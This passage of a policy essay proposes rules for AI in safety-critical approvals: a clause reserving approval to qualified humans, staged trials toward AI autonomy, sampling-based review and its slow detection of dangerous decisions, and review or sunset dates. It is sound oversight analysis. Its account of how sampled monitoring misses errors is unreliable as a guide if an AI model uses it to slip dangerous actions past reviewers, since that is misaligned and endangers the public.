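1. **Reserved function.** Only a qualified person may approve a structural design, a building's life-safety compliance, the certification of a product or plant, or an irreversible physical action. To approve something is to let it go ahead.
2. **Assistance.** Software may draft, calculate, check and recommend. It may also hold up an approval until a qualified person has answered its objection in writing.
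3. **Review.** The qualified person must have the expertise, information and time to evaluate the work, and must be free to refuse it without penalty. Each year, the employer must plant errors in the work of its reviewers at their normal workload. If they find fewer than 80 percent of the serious ones, the employer must reduce the workload or improve the review.
4. **Protective actions.** Equipment may move automatically to a state that a qualified person has designated as safe. It may restore service automatically only under conditions that a qualified person has approved in advance.
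5. **Routine permits.** A building authority may let software issue permits for a listed type of project if the software applies fixed rules that the authority has tested, and if a person inspects the finished work.
6. **Records and reports.** The employer must record the software's version and output, the reviewer's name, the time she spent, and every change or refusal. It must report any serious error that someone discovers after approval.
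7. **Penalties.** Each approval that breaks these rules is a separate violation. The employer is liable as well as the reviewer if it set the workload.

The revised clause gives sensible answers in all four cases, but its 80 percent threshold is a choice, and a city might want a higher one for hospitals. Small tests are also unreliable. A reviewer tested on 14 planted errors would have to find all of them to show with 95 percent confidence that she finds at least 80 percent of serious errors. A reviewer who finds 90 percent of errors would manage that only 23 percent of the time (0.9¹⁴). The employer should therefore pool results across reviewers. If ten reviewers together find 170 out of 200 planted errors, their true average is probably between 80 and 90 percent.

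Designating a safe state can be difficult too. Cutting the power to a damaged line protects people near it but can endanger people who depend on the supply. Under the clause, the person who designates the state makes that judgement, and at least has time to think about it before an emergency.

### How long should a staged trial last?

Item 5 excludes software that learned its behaviour from data, however well it performs. A staged trial gives such a system a way to earn more freedom. It might have three stages:

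1. The AI records a recommendation in every case, and staff decide without seeing it.
2. Staff see the recommendation and approve or reject it.
3. The AI acts alone, and staff review a sample of its decisions afterwards.

SB 1011's trial resembled the second stage because a human had to audit and approve all changes. The first stage is the same silent comparison that could test AI certifiers. It produces better evidence than the second because the AI's answers are compared with those of people it can't influence.

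The bill set the trial at 18 months unless the regulator chose a different period. Months are a poor measure of evidence because some AIs make far more recommendations than others in the same time. An AI that made 20 switching recommendations a day would produce about 11,000 in 18 months. If none were dangerous, the utility could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous recommendations was below about one in 3,700. An AI that made one recommendation a month would produce only 18, and if none were dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 15 percent at the same confidence level.

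A minimum number of cases is therefore more useful, though a minimum period still makes sense. A power grid behaves differently in a heatwave and in a winter storm, and 18 months would include every season at least once. The rule also has to cover updates, because the supplier may have withdrawn the original model by the end of a long trial. A reasonable compromise would be to run each new version on all the recorded cases and then hold a shorter live trial.

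### When should the rule relax?

Drafters should write the threshold for moving to the next stage into the rule before the trial starts. Otherwise, the utility and its supplier will have spent a lot of money by the time anyone decides what counts as success, and they will be tempted to accept whatever result they got. The threshold has to specify the largest acceptable error rate, the number of cases and who judges them. The judge shouldn't be the supplier or anyone whose bonus depends on the result.

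The rule also needs a procedure for returning decisions to humans, because sampling finds problems slowly. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions a month, staff review 10 percent of them, and an update makes one decision in 200 dangerous. Even if staff recognise every dangerous decision they review, the chance that they find at least one in the first month is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. After three months it is 78 percent, by which time the AI will have made about 15 dangerous decisions.

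A delay in finding errors might be acceptable for changes to a thermostat, but not for cutting structural members. So the size of the sample that humans review should depend on how much harm an error can do before someone finds it. The rule should also tighten faster than it relaxes. A single dangerous error could return the system to case-by-case approval, while relaxing the rule again would require another full set of clean cases.

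### What should expire?

Rules about AI go out of date quickly, which was one of the New Hampshire House committee's reasons for rejecting SB 640. Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it, which gives them a reason to review it. But the rule could also lapse because they are busy or can't agree, and a state could then lose its ban on AI approval without anyone having decided that AI was ready.

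A review date is safer than an expiry date because the rule stays in force while someone studies it. The Vermont bill gives the state's AI advisory council until January 15, 2027 to report on the use of AI by mental health professionals and recommend changes. However, legislators can ignore a report, and an outdated restriction may then survive for decades.

Drafters can also set different review and expiry dates for different parts of a rule. In the model clause, the duty to have a qualified person approve designs could stay in force with a review every three years, while each permission for software to issue permits would expire after three years or after a major update. Anyone who wanted to keep using the software would then have to produce new evidence. This is a fair burden for a company that sells permit software to hundreds of cities, but less fair for a small town whose permission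 expires because the state is slow to process the renewal. An application filed on time should therefore keep the permission in force until the state decides, unless inspectors have found a serious problem.
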